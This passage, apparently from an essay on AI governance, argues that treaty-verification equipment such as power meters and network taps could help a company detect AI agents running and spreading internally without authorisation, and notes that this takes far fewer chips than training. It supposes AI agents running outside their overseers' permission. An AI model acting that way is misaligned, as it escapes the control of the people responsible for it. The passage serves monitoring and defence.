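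Treaties between states would not directly stop AI agents that spread inside a company, but some of the equipment for verifying treaties might. If power meters and network taps show more computing work than a company has authorised, the cause could be a secret project by its managers or a group of AIs running without permission, and the same check would reveal either. A company could install this equipment now without waiting for a rival to agree. But it would have to look for much smaller discrepancies than a treaty inspector does, because running a group of agents takes far fewer chips than a large training run.
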